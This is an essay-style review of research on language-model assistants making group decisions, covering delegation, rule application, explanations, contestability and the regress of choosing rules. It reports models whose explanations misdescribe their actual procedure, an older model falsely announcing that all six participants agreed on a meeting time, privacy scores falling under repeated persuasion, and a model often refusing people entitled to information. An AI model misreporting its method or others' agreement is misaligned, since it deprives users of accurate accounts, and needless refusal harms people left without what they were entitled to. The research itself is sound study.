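The models differ a lot. On the film ratings with authority delegated, Qwen picked the additive winner 86.0% of the time and Claude 40.5%, so they must have recommended different options for at least 45% of the pairs of people. Claude was the most protective of the less satisfied person in every column, which might suit Cai. GPT came close to always picking the additive winner on random numbers but picked it only slightly more than half the time on film ratings, so the table doesn't show that GPT "uses the additive rule". Perhaps it is more willing to choose the more even option when the totals are close, as they often are when people rate films within a star or two of each other.

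Telling a model to use its own judgment changed what it picked, but the direction varied by model. GPT moved away from the additive winner on random ratings and showed no reliable change on films. Claude and Qwen moved towards it in both sets, Qwen by more than 20 percentage points. The delegating request also asked for an explanation, so Du's results don't show how much of the shift came from the delegation itself. Still, friends who write "use whatever method you think is fair" may get a different trip from friends who just write "pick one", though they would probably expect the two requests to mean the same thing.

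The picks also varied between identical requests. Du ran the same request twice on 250 conflict profiles, with authority left open, and GPT's pick changed in 8.0% of cases, Qwen's in 10.0% and Claude's in 20.4%. When Du presented the same numbers as a choice of restaurant or trip instead of abstract options, GPT's pick changed in about 15% of cases and Qwen's in 14% to 18%. Claude's changed in 20% to 24%, little more often than when the request was repeated.

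These rates say something about how the models choose. Suppose Claude decided each case by tossing a weighted coin that came up "additive" 44% of the time. Two runs would then differ in

$$2 \times 0.44 \times 0.56 \approx 49\%$$

of cases, well above the 20% that Du found. For Qwen the same sum gives 48%, against 10%. If the repeated cases were like the main ones, both models were mostly responding to something in the particular ratings, perhaps how badly the additive winner treated one of the two people. That is roughly what defenders of assistant judgment hope for. For GPT the sum gives about 9%, close to the 8% observed, so its rare departures from the highest total could be little more than chance.

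Even 8% is awkward for a group, though, because Cai or Ana can ask again after an unwelcome answer and might get a better one. Zheng and colleagues found that a model's implicit weights drift when it scores group plans, and here the decision itself varies in a similar way.

### Laying out the choice instead of making it

When the user kept rule authority and the approaches conflicted, the models almost always set out which option each approach would select and asked the user which approach to use. GPT did this in 99.9% of the conflict cases, and Claude and Qwen did it in all of them. Du calls this structured deferral. For the three friends' original table, the assistant might say that trip C has the highest total, trip B avoids leaving anyone very unhappy, and trip A is the first choice of two of the three, then ask which of these matters most to the group.

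The finding is less impressive than the percentages make it look, because the request told the models to consult the user when approaches conflicted. Following that instruction explains most of the result, though the models still had to recognize for themselves when approaches conflicted.

The controls test that recognition. When both users had the same favorite, so that there was no conflict to resolve, GPT recommended it every time under the same instruction, Claude in 98.5% of cases and Qwen in 82.8%. On the whole, the models didn't treat the instruction as a ban on recommending anything.

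The other control, in which the two rules agreed but the favorites differed, is harder to interpret. Suppose Ana rates the hills 10, a lake 8 and the coast 2, while Ben rates them 2, 8 and 10. The lake wins by both the additive rule and least misery. In such cases GPT made a recommendation only 1.0% of the time, Qwen 20.3% and Claude 65.3%. GPT arguably read the instruction more accurately than Claude did, because taking turns would send Ana and Ben to the hills or the coast, so reasonable approaches do lead to different choices. Still, most people in that position would probably prefer to be told to go to the lake.

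Even where structured deferral is correct, it makes a group answer a question about method before it gets a film, which soon becomes tiresome at a weekly film night. A quicker habit would be for the assistant to name one option and say in a sentence which option another approach would have led to. Du didn't test this, but it would show the group that the choice of method was also a decision and let anyone object to it.

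A bigger problem is who gets the question. If Ana is typing, she sees which trip each rule gives before she chooses a rule. She can then pick the rule that gives the trip she wants, just as an assistant can, and present her choice to Ben and Cai as a matter of principle. The question gives the choice of rule back to the group only if the whole group sees it.

Du's audit has other limits too. Each case is one request and one reply, so users never discuss the options or change their minds. All preferences are given as numbers, so the model never has to decide how much weight to give a statement like "anything but horror". With only two users, a majority can never settle a disagreement, and adding a third might well bring out habits that the test couldn't detect. An update to any of the models could also change the shares. The main result, that models pick an option without raising the choice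 of rule, seems more likely to last than any one percentage because it held for three models and both sets of ratings.

### Applying a rule that the group has stated

Arithmetic errors don't explain the differences between models. Du also told each model to apply the additive rule, and separately least misery, to 250 of the random conflict profiles, and all 1,500 answers were correct. A group of two that states one of these rules for five options can therefore expect GPT, Claude and Qwen to apply it correctly and agree with one another.

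Less is certain about larger decisions. In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) tested how well models apply a rule as the number of ratings grows. They generated 1,000 groups of two, four or eight members, with random ratings for 5, 10, 25 or 50 options, so each case had between 10 ratings, as in Du's audit, and 400. For each group, they described one of four rules in words and asked the model which option won. The rules were the additive rule, least misery, approval voting and most pleasure, which are among the six in their later restaurant study. If several options tied, any of them counted as correct.

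The four models were small enough to run on a user's own machine. The best, Phi-4, was right in 83% of all cases and the weakest two in 56%. Phi-4 was nearly perfect with up to 80 ratings and then declined, and all four did worse with 100 or more. Accuracy was highest for the most pleasure rule, at 82%, and lowest, at 58%, for least misery, which is the rule a nervous member is most likely to ask for.

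How the ratings were written down made a surprising difference. The table shows how often Phi-4 found a correct winner among 50 options.

| Ratings to consider | Listed option by option | Listed member by member | Ordinary table | Option by option, with three solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (two members) | 74% | 59% | 58% | 93% |
| 200 (four members) | 53% | 24% | 45% | 92% |
| 400 (eight members) | 40% | 16% | 40% | 71% |

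When each friend sends in their own scores, the ratings are naturally listed member by member. This format gave the worst results for groups of four and eight. To apply the additive rule, the model has to find one number in every member's list for each option. Including three solved examples in the request helped far more than anything else the researchers tried. Asking the model to explain its answer raised its overall accuracy on these cases by 2 percentage points, and using real film titles instead of "item 1" and "item 2" lowered it by 4.

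These percentages don't describe current assistants. The three models in Du's audit are much more capable than a model with 14 billion parameters from 2024 or so, and an assistant that can write and run a few lines of code doesn't need to add up the numbers itself. But the perfect score in Du's audit covers only 10 ratings per decision, so it doesn't show whether larger models start making mistakes with more ratings, or at what point. Eight friends choosing among 25 restaurants produce 200 ratings. Mistakes are also harder to notice at that size, since Ben can check nine numbers in his head but is unlikely to check 200.

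### Several people talking to one assistant

When group members write to the assistant themselves instead of supplying a table of ratings, it must also keep track of who said what. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* reports tests of 26 models on tasks of this kind, using invented offices and simulated employees. The researchers fixed in advance how much each person's wishes counted, so the tests measure whether models follow a stated policy when several people are involved, not how they would balance the interests themselves.

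In the first task, between two and ten people send instructions, each with a stated level of authority, and the model must follow the higher authority where instructions conflict. For example, a chief executive might want to halt a project that an engineer wants to continue. The researchers checked whether the answers met simple requirements such as a word limit. Nearly every model met fewer of these requirements when the instructions conflicted, even though the prompt specified how to resolve the conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol met 94.2% of them when the instructions were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. The open model GLM-5.3 went from 94.2% to 91.2%, and Qwen3.5-397B from 92.4% to 82.0%.

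Spelling out the policy more fully didn't reliably help. The researchers gave four models a register of everyone's identity, role and authority, and an explicit procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B improved by 7.3 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse by 5.8, and the changes for the other two were too small to be sure of.

The researchers also tried giving the most authority to the people with the most junior titles, and explained in the prompt that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models did equally well either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, which suggests that it still gave some weight to seniority despite the stated rule. A group of friends has no job titles, but one of them usually organizes things, and a model could make similar assumptions about that person when the group has stated no rule. The researchers suggest that, without an explicit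 way of settling conflicts, models may favor whoever writes most assertively. They did not test this.

Scheduling was the hardest task. The model had to find a meeting time that every required person could attend, sometimes by asking for availability that people hadn't volunteered. GLM-5.3 succeeded most often, in 80.1% of cases, compared with 69.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Success rates fell as groups grew from two people towards twenty. In one failure, an older model, Llama-3-70B, proposed Wednesday at 10:30 to six people. One replied that he had system maintenance then and could do only 11:00 or 14:00, but the model announced that everyone had agreed on 10:30.

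In a follow-up experiment, the researchers kept the participants, calendars and constraints the same but had a single organizer speak for everybody. With all availability disclosed at the start, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 66.4% to 89.7%, and GPT-5.2's from 63.0% to 94.4%. Across four models, the gain was 15 to 32 points. Since the scheduling problem hadn't changed, most of the models' difficulty apparently lay in telling the speakers apart. The absolute figures are less reliable, because replacing the model that played the employees with a weaker one lowered success by 3 to 28 points.

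If Ana collects the three friends' wishes and passes them on, the assistant will probably make fewer mistakes, but it will hear from Ben and Cai only through her. If all three write for themselves, Cai can mention the seasickness directly, but the assistant is more likely to lose track of it. A shared table that each friend fills in avoids most of both problems, though it leaves out their reasons.

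Assistants may also reveal what people tell them in confidence. In a task where some people tried to talk the model into revealing restricted information, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but often refused people who were entitled to the information. Friends rarely try to trick an assistant this way, but someone who tells it privately that the flight costs too much still relies on it not to reveal that later in a long conversation.

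### What developers tell their models

Companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, and these are relevant to joint decisions even where the company had something else in mind. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 edition) ranks instructions by authority. Rules that nobody can override come first, then OpenAI's system messages, then instructions from developers building on the model, then those from users, and finally defaults that context can override. Messages from end users share one "user" role. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier.

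That principle is sensible for one person who changes her mind, but it could produce odd results with three people in the same role. Suppose Ana writes "go with the majority" and a minute later Cai writes "no, take the highest total". Read literally, the principle means Cai's rule applies until someone writes a different one. A model that tracks who wrote each message needn't read it so literally, because OpenAI also tells models to consider the intent behind instructions and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate. OpenAI announced group chats a few weeks after the date of this edition.

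Copying messages into the chat creates a different imbalance. OpenAI tells its models that instructions inside quoted text carry no authority unless a legitimate instruction grants it. This protects people against malicious text on a web page. But if Ana pastes in a quoted message from Cai that reads "drop any trip that somebody can't face", the model should treat it as information about what Cai wants and follow Ana's own instructions about what to do with it. She could fix this by telling the assistant to give all three messages equal standing. A developer, who ranks above users, could also build a rule into a travel app and prevent the group from changing it.

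*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, makes a similar distinction. It defines "principals", who include users, as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. Claude should also consider other people's interests, but it doesn't act for them. When it negotiates for someone, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. If the friends share a channel and each writes to Claude, all three would count as users by Anthropic's definition. If only Ana writes, Ben and Cai look more like non-principals. Because she asked for a choice that suits all three, serving her should still mean treating them fairly, but their standing comes from her request.

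Anthropic also takes a position on rules and judgment, though it concerns how to guide Claude, not how Claude should combine people's wishes. It prefers judgment in most cases because rules fail to anticipate every situation. It grants that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate. It thinks they make most sense when errors would be severe, when judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would reward manipulation. The last two conditions fit joint decisions quite well, because Claude's pick changed in a fifth of Du's repeated cases, and members who know that the assistant is weighing their interests have a reason to exaggerate.

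The constitution also tells Claude to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". A request seems ambiguous when two reasonable rules give different answers, yet Claude Sonnet 5 named an option without asking in 97.9% of such cases. The ambiguity may go unnoticed unless someone works out both answers, or a model trained to be helpful may take "pick one" to mean that the user doesn't want to hear about it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior might not always match the constitution.

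A written default would be more predictable than either habit. OpenAI gives this reason for having defaults, saying that working out every answer from general principles "makes model behavior less predictable for people". A default for joint decisions might tell the model to name one option, mention the approach behind it, and switch to another if the group asks. Friends who say "pick one for us" could then know roughly what to expect. The developer would still be choosing the starting rule for every group that didn't think to object, much as the designers of PolyLens and MusicFX did, but the rule would be in a public document.

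## Can members see and challenge how the decision was made

Ben and Cai could read a published default to learn roughly how an assistant chooses, but it wouldn't show how the assistant made this particular decision. If the assistant picks trip A, Cai will want to know how the friends' wishes led to that choice and whether objecting could change it.

### Predicting, recomputing and understanding

Legibility involves members being able to predict a decision before the assistant makes it, recompute it afterwards, and understand the reasons for it. They may be able to do some of these but not others.

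A stated rule lets members predict the result and recompute it themselves. If the friends have agreed on least misery and can all see the table, Ben can work out that trip B will win before anybody asks the assistant, and Cai can check the answer in a few seconds. If the ratings are private, they can predict less, although Ben still knows that a trip he rates 4 can't score above 4. The rule doesn't explain why it should be used, though. The table shows that B's lowest rating is 5, but if Cai asks why the lowest rating should decide, the friends have to remember what they wanted from the rule when they agreed on it.

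An assistant that uses its judgment can give reasons. Suppose it writes that it chose B because Cai gets seasick, Ben is short of money and Ana can sail another time. All three can follow these reasons and decide whether they are convincing. But they couldn't have predicted the choice and can't recompute it, because the assistant hasn't stated how much seasickness counts against Ana's wish to sail. They also can't tell how it would treat Ana's hay fever next month.

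Explanations can also have purposes that have little to do with showing how a decision was made. Felfernig and colleagues list several, including persuading people to choose an item, increasing their trust and making them more tolerant of a system's recommendations. In an example they call "tactful", the system tells a member who isn't keen on an item that a close friend thinks it is an excellent choice. This may avoid conflict, but the member learns nothing about how the system combined the ratings.

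### Explanations that don't match the choice

A reason is only useful to Cai if it influenced the decision. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, compared the recommendations of four small language models with the procedures described in the models' explanations. They invented 1,500 groups of four people and gave each person random ratings, from 0 to 100, for 25, 50 or 75 options. They asked each model to list the top ten options for the group and explain its procedure to someone who knew nothing about recommender systems.

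The researchers then scored how closely each list matched the one a given rule would have produced, with 1 being a perfect match. The table shows the scores for the additive rule next to the share of explanations in which the model said it had averaged the ratings.

| Model | Match with additive rule, 25 options | Match with additive rule, 75 options | Claimed to average, 25 options | Claimed to average, 75 options |
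|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 21% | 74% |
| Mistral NeMo | 0.89 | 0.74 | 67% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 74% | 79% |
| Phi-4 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 97% | 94% |
| Random list | 0.67 | 0.41 | – | – |

Every member rated every option, so ranking options by average gives the same order as ranking them by total. A model that averaged without mistakes would have matched the additive rule perfectly, and none did. Phi-4's explanations nearly always described averaging, yet it scored only 0.81 with 75 options. The explanations don't show whether it made mistakes while averaging or used another method and described averaging because that is the usual one.

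With 25 or 50 options, Gemma 3's lists were closer to those of the most-pleasure rule, which looks only at the highest rating, than to those of the additive rule, but most of its explanations described averaging. The difference could matter a lot to a group, because an option that one member rates 100 and three rate 0 ranks at the top under the most-pleasure rule and near the bottom under averaging.

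Other explanations were too vague to check. With 25 options, about three-quarters of Llama's explanations relied on popularity without defining it, as in "I recommended the most popular items". As the number of options grew, more of Mistral's and Phi-4's explanations gave a diverse list as a goal. The options had labels instead of names and no descriptions, so it's hard to see what diversity could have meant.

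Waterschoot and colleagues compared overall patterns rather than checking each explanation against its own list. They sorted the explanations by key phrases, and the results agreed reasonably well with a hand check of 100 explanations. Today's larger models would probably get more of the sums right, but that wouldn't make their accounts of their own methods accurate. Neither a pick that matches a rule nor a model's claim to have applied the rule proves that the model did so.

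If the assistant says it chose B because of Cai's seasickness, the friends can test that reason by sending the same request without mentioning the seasickness and seeing whether it still chooses B. The assistant may change its choice even when the request is the same, so they would need to send each version several times. That is probably too much effort for choosing a film, but it might be worth ten minutes before a holiday.

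### Whether explaining a rule helps

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a short explanation of a known rule helps, in a randomized experiment with 271 people. Participants saw invented groups of five friends who had rated ten restaurants from 1 to 5. Four of the friends had similar tastes and one didn't, like a larger version of Ana, Ben and Cai's group. Each participant saw recommendations from only one rule: the additive rule, least misery or approval voting, which here counted ratings above 3. A third of the participants got no explanation, a third got a sentence about the rule, and a third got the sentence and a bar chart.

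After six practice rounds, the participants answered six questions about new groups. Two were about which restaurant the system would recommend, two about which change would alter a recommendation, and two about whether a recommendation was correct. The table gives the share of right answers.

| Explanation | Predict the recommendation | Find a change that alters it | Spot an error |
|---|---|---|---|
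| None | 73% | 52% | 82% |
| Sentence | 81% | 54% | 91% |
| Sentence and chart | 74% | 53% | 84% |

Explanations made no statistically significant difference to participants' overall scores or to how well they thought they understood the system. The researchers suspect that people stop looking once they understand something well enough, and that seeing the ratings and earlier choices was already enough. The rule mattered more than the explanations. Compared with people who saw approval voting, those who saw least misery scored higher, and those who saw the additive rule felt they understood their rule better.

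These results are quite encouraging about rules. Without any explanation, most people could predict what a rule would do and notice when someone had applied it wrongly, though guessing would get half of the error questions right. They did much worse at finding a change that would alter the result, and spent nearly two minutes on each of those questions, compared with less than a minute on the others. A member has to answer that kind of question before objecting. Ben, for example, needs to know whether the result would have changed if the assistant had recorded his 4 as a 6. An assistant could work this out for him, which would probably help more than another sentence about the rule.

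An explanation can be wrong even when the rule works properly. For least misery, participants read that nobody in the group had a real problem with the restaurant. That fits trip B, whose lowest rating is 5. But if the lowest ratings of the three trips were 0, 1 and 2, least misery would correctly pick the trip with the 2, and somebody would have a real problem with it. A more exact version in Felfernig and colleagues' examples names the member whose low rating set the option's score. Anyone can check this version, but it tells the whole group that Ben was the obstacle.

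Explanations of rules don't seem to make decisions feel fairer either. Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, with 399 and 288 participants, in which the choice of rule affected people's judgments but explaining it had no effect on perceived fairness, expected agreement or satisfaction. *Towards Social Choice-based Explanations in Group Recommender Systems* (2019) reported more positive results, but its participants judged each explanation together with the rule behind it, so the rule may account for some of the benefit. Its finding about repeated decisions still seems useful. Explanations that mention how satisfied members were with earlier decisions improve perceived fairness. The current table of ratings doesn't include that information, while it already shows most of what a sentence about the rule would say.

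The participants in these experiments judged groups they didn't belong to. Someone who has just lost a holiday might read an explanation more carefully, or trust it less.

### Control over the process and over the outcome

Psychological research by Thibaut and Walker linked fairness to control in 1975, and later researchers distinguish two kinds of control. As Lee and colleagues describe them, process control is influence over what evidence the decision-maker considers, how people present it and which rules govern its interpretation. Outcome control is the ability to appeal or change a decision after it is made.

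The friends have process control when they write their own ratings, put trips on the list and choose the rule. They have outcome control if they can send the answer back to be reconsidered. A group-chosen rule gives them a lot of process control but no outcome control unless they add an appeal. Under assistant judgment, they influence the process by giving reasons, and the outcome only if the assistant will reconsider. A standard argument for outcome control, which Lee and colleagues take from the psychologist Gerald Leventhal, is that even competent and well-meaning decision-makers make mistakes.

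Their experiment with Spliddit is still informative, although the website runs a fixed algorithm and not a language model. In the experiment, 23 groups of two to seven people divided snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 each, which they then took home. Each member privately assigned points to the items, and the algorithm looked for the division with the largest product of the members' gains. Levine and colleagues use the same quantity to define the ideal agreement in their contractualist proposal.

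Participants rated the fairness of the result from 1 to 7 three times. They gave the first rating after seeing only who got what, and the second after seeing a step-by-step account of the algorithm's standard of fairness and a table of everyone's points and items. They gave the third after each person had tried out changes to the division and the group had discussed them face to face and settled on a final version.

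| | Result only | After the explanations | After the chance to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share, 44 people who first found it fair | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own share, the other 27 | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Group's division, 28 people who first found it fair | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Group's division, the other 43 | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |

After the explanations, satisfied people became less satisfied and dissatisfied people became somewhat more satisfied. Part of this would probably have happened anyway, since people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time. Across all 71 people, average satisfaction with one's own share fell from 5.38 to 5.19, while average satisfaction with the group's division rose from 4.79 to 5.04. The chance to adjust raised these averages to 6.00 and 5.92.

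The interviews suggest that the explanations reassured some participants and bothered others. One woman who had received more items than the other participant wondered whether he had let her have them because she was a woman, then saw that he had only wanted particular ones. Others had assumed that everybody got their first choice and were unhappy to learn otherwise. Eight people found that the algorithm's idea of fairness differed from their own, and at least one of them had accepted it until he saw the uneven result. The friends could also agree on a rule that sounded fine and then find it unfair once they saw its result.

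The finding that clear standards alone don't raise perceived fairness has weaker support than the others. Lee and colleagues surveyed people after they had seen both the standard and the table, so they have no separate ratings for the standard. Their evidence comes from interviews, in which participants said the explanation of the standard alone didn't make them trust the algorithm.

The chance to adjust made the division seem fairer, even though only 22% of the groups changed anything. Many people tried alternatives and concluded that none was better. Discussion brought out reasons that the points did not show. One woman wanted an item for her flight, and another participant felt she should have it because she had "a real reason". Outcome control gave these groups some of what defenders of judgment want from an assistant. But every group went through the same stages in the same order, with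 no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the gain in perceived fairness came from the power to change the result and how much from talking.

Seeing the numbers also made it harder for some people to object to the result. After the explanations, 42 people felt partly responsible for the result, and 12 blamed unsatisfactory results on the members instead of the algorithm. One said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault". In one group, a participant wanted to give an item to somebody who valued it more, but a third person pointed out that this would lower the giver's total, and the group did not make the change. Seven people found it hard to say they were unhappy because their own points suggested that they had done well.

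If Cai politely gave the boat a 5 and later complains about it, Ana and Ben can point to the table. Clear records help members dispute the numbers, but they can also be used to silence someone whose complaint is about something the numbers left out.

### Grounds for a challenge

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use as grounds to demand that a decision be revoked. The friends need that information and someone who has to act on it.

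Under a group-chosen rule, a member can dispute the inputs, how the rule was applied, or the rule itself. Suppose the additive rule has selected trip C with 19 points, against 17 each for A and B, and Ben notices that the assistant misread his rating of C as a 4. If he gave C a 3, it still wins with 18. If he gave it a 1, C falls to 16 and the friends need a tie-break between A and B. An error in applying the rule is just as easy to settle, since anyone can add the numbers again.

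Disputing the rule is harder, because everyone agreed to it and anyone who objects after losing sounds like a bad loser. Under majority rule, though, it may be Cai's only ground for objecting. Cai can see that Ana and Ben both put trip A first, so no correction to Cai's own ratings can change the result. The objection is more persuasive if a situation has come up that nobody considered when they agreed to the rule, but even then the group may prefer to change the rule only for future decisions.

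*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that the source of an error can lie beyond a model's internal logic, so a mistake may be in neither the rule nor the weighing. For example, the assistant might weigh the friends' wishes sensibly but rely on an old web page that describes trip A as a coastal walk. Cai would need to see the information about each trip that the assistant relied on, because an account of how it balanced sailing against seasickness would not reveal the error.

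Under assistant judgment, Cai has to dispute a weighing that nobody can inspect, and an explanation helps less than it seems to. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) ranks the grounds for overturning an algorithm's decision by strength. The strongest is that the decision is wrong about the person. The next strongest is that it misjudges what the available information warranted. Explanations of the model, even combined with human intuition, support only the weaker grounds that the model gets some similar case wrong or is inaccurate on similar cases overall. Other evidence, such as equally good models disagreeing about the same case, can support stronger grounds.

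This ranking was built for decisions that can be right or wrong, such as predictions about borrowers, so it fits a choice of trip only loosely. How much Cai would enjoy a week on a boat is a matter of fact, and Cai usually knows the answer best, though there may be no fact about how much weight Cai should get. An assistant that writes down its estimates therefore gives Cai much stronger grounds for a challenge than one that only describes in general terms how it balanced everyone's interests. Disagreement between assistants is also useful evidence. If three assistants read the same messages and recommend three different trips, Ana can hardly claim that the messages showed A was the right choice.

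Cai can also bring new reasons, but a rule based on ratings won't take them into account unless the friends have provided for them. It is hard to decide how easily new reasons should change the assistant's decision. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) raises this question for models that help decide legal cases. A decision-maker should be open to compelling arguments without being so impressionable that the better advocate always wins. To measure this, the researchers had models decide legal questions with no agreed answer after reading arguments by stronger or weaker advocates on each side. If a model's decision depends on who argued, it is responding to the advocacy as well as to the facts and the law.

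The same worry applies to the friends, since they have no agreed answer either. Ana may write a better appeal than Cai. The friends could reduce this advantage by limiting each appeal to one sentence that states the new fact without arguing for it, and by letting the other two reply before the assistant reconsiders. If the assistant changes its mind, they still don't know whether the new fact persuaded it or it would have changed its pick anyway.

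Researchers don't seem to have tested yet what happens when a group member contests a language model's joint decision. The closest work concerns decisions about one person. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) describes ArgEval, a decision aid designed to let people contest its recommendations. In a medical example, ArgEval recommended the correct radiotherapy but misranked the unsuitable options. The researchers contested its recommendations for that output and measured the effect on its performance. The word "globally" suggests that a successful challenge should be able to improve more than the case that prompted it. A group gets a similar benefit when it amends its rule after an appeal.

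### A final rule or a judgment that can be reopened

Suppose the assistant could settle a decision for Cai's group either by a rule that everyone can check but no one can appeal, or by an opaque judgment that it will reconsider on request. Which is worse for Cai depends on what goes wrong.

If the assistant has misread a rating, the rule is better. Cai can prove the mistake, and Ana and Ben would find it awkward to insist on a plainly wrong sum, whatever they agreed about appeals. Under the opaque judgment, Cai might never find out that the assistant took "I don't mind boats in photos" to mean that boats were fine, and then the right to reopen the decision would be of little use.

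If the rule works as intended and the result is still terrible for Cai, the assistant's judgment is better. A final majority vote gives Cai no way to mention a recent operation, but telling the assistant about it in one sentence might be enough to change the trip.

Usually the decision was made properly and a member is just disappointed with it. In these cases a rule whose result is final works better than assistant judgment that any member can ask to reopen. If Cai gets the assistant to change the group's trip from A to B, Ana can ask it to reconsider, and then Cai can ask again. The trip may go to whoever is willing to argue longest, which puts quiet members at a disadvantage.

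For a weekly film, a rule with no appeal seems the less harmful option, since a bad film wastes one evening and the group can change the rule before the next one. For an expensive holiday, the assistant's judgment seems better because Cai can reopen the decision.

In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the average rating among people who started out unhappy with their own share rose by 0.48 after the explanations and by a further 1.18 after the chance to adjust. But those people could see everyone's points while they adjusted, so the results don't show how satisfied people would be with a right to reopen a decision when they can't see how it was made. Lee and colleagues suggest that transparency and a right to reopen could work differently if people had only one of them.

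Members can feel that a decision is fair without having a real chance to change it. Lee and colleagues cite research in which people found outcomes fairer when they could express their opinions, even after the decision was final. Members might therefore give a good rating to an assistant that answers every objection politely but never changes anything. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which is about AI-backed decisions that affect the public, calls for an impartial reconsideration within a set time, a duty to respond to substantial points, and a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any changes to the rules. It warns that without these, appeals teach people that "process" is "a performance".

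### A record and an appeal for three friends

Three friends don't need a public register, but they can have a small version of each of these things. The assistant could keep a record like this one and post it where all three can see it.

| Entry | What it would contain for this trip |
|---|---|
| Options | Trips A, B and C, who suggested each, and the main facts with their source ("A: seven nights on a boat, from the operator's website") |
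| Wishes | Each friend's ratings, which that friend has confirmed |
| Method | "Highest total. In a tie, the trip with the higher lowest rating." All three agreed to this on March 2 |
| Result | C has 19, A has 17, B has 17. C leads by 2 points |
| Past trips | Where the friends went before and how each of them rated it |
| Appeals | Open until Thursday at 8 p.m. Nobody books before then |

Stating the 2-point lead spares people the kind of calculation that participants got wrong about half the time in the experiment by Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues. If the friends had asked for the assistant's judgment, the record would replace the method with the assistant's estimate of how much each friend would enjoy each trip, its main reasons, and one change that would have led it to a different trip. If Cai told only the assistant that the flight was too expensive, the assistant should ask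 Cai what it may put in the record.

A member could appeal over a wrong input, a wrong calculation, or a relevant fact that the group didn't have. If an input or calculation is wrong, the assistant corrects the error and reruns the rule, which takes no judgment. An objection to the rule itself goes on the list for next time, unless all three members agree to change it now.

New facts cause most of the difficulty, because a good record also shows members how to cheat. Ben can see that C loses if he lowers his rating from 4 to 1, so second thoughts about a rating shouldn't be grounds for a challenge. Suppose instead he finds out that trip C involves a nine-hour bus ride that the website didn't mention. Ana and Cai can check this, and then all three rate C again. If they give it 4, 2 and 9, its total drops to 15, which leaves A and B tied for first on 17, and the agreed tie-break selects B.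 Ana and Ben both prefer B to C, so they might exaggerate their dislike of the bus ride, but they can do so only if the bus ride is real.

Someone may have to decide whether a fact is relevant enough to reopen the ratings. The conversation that produced the decision isn't an ideal place to review it, so the friends could start a new one, give it the record with letters in place of names, and ask only whether the fact is new and relevant, not which trip to take. For a more independent opinion, they could use another company's model, provided they name it beforehand so that Ben can't look for one that agrees with him.

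For film night, one line with the totals is enough, and the group can make up for a bad decision with the next film. For trips, the friends should keep records of past decisions. If three appeals in a row have been about boats, they probably need to change the rule.

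## Who chooses the rule, and by what rule

According to the friends' record, all three agreed on March 2 to use the highest total. If they hadn't agreed, they would have needed another way to choose a rule, such as a vote, and then a rule for counting the vote. A rule that picks a trip is a first-level rule, a rule that picks a first-level rule is a second-level rule, and so on. If a group uses a rule to choose a rule, it always needs one from the next level up, so the regress ends only if the group adopts a rule at some level without using another rule to choose it.

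James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised the problem in their 1962 book about constitutions. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) quotes their question: "How is the rule itself chosen?"

Having the friends choose a rule instead of a trip doesn't narrow the choice. Suppose they already know all nine ratings and rate each rule by the trip it gives them.

| Rule | Trip it picks | Ana | Ben | Cai | Sum | Lowest rating |
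|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | A | 9 | 8 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Least misery | B | 6 | 5 | 6 | 17 | 5 |
| Additive rule | C | 5 | 4 | 10 | 19 | 4 |

This is the original table with rules in place of trips. If the friends choose a rule by majority, majority wins by two votes to one. If they add up the ratings, the additive rule wins with 19, and if they go by the lowest rating, least misery wins with 5. Choosing a rule for choosing the rule would produce the same table again. Each rule selects itself, so that is no reason to prefer one of them. Whoever decides how to count the vote on the rules in effect chooses the trip.

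Members could care about more than the result. Cai might think majority rule is fair even when it leads to a week on a boat. But *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) cites research on real elections in which voters often preferred the rules that helped their candidate.

In a 1980 article, reprinted as *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (Riker 1982), the political scientist William Riker drew a broader conclusion, calling institutions "congealed tastes". People choose rules partly for the results they expect, so people who keep losing under a rule have a reason to attack the rule itself. If Ana and Ben outvote Cai on the hills and the coast twenty times, the next argument will probably be about voting. Riker also calls institutions "unstable constants", which suggests that they last for a while but not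 forever. A film club may want no more than a year without arguments about its method.

### Rules that would choose themselves

Semih Koray turned the test in the table into a formal requirement. A rule is self-selective if a group that uses it to choose among rival rules ends up choosing that same rule. It is universally self-selective if this happens for any set of rivals and any rankings by the members. Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, considers rules that use only rankings, treat all options alike and pick any option that everybody ranks first. Among these, only dictatorships are universally self-selective. A dictatorship is self-selective because a member who decides everything, such as Ana, will also choose the rule that lets her decide.

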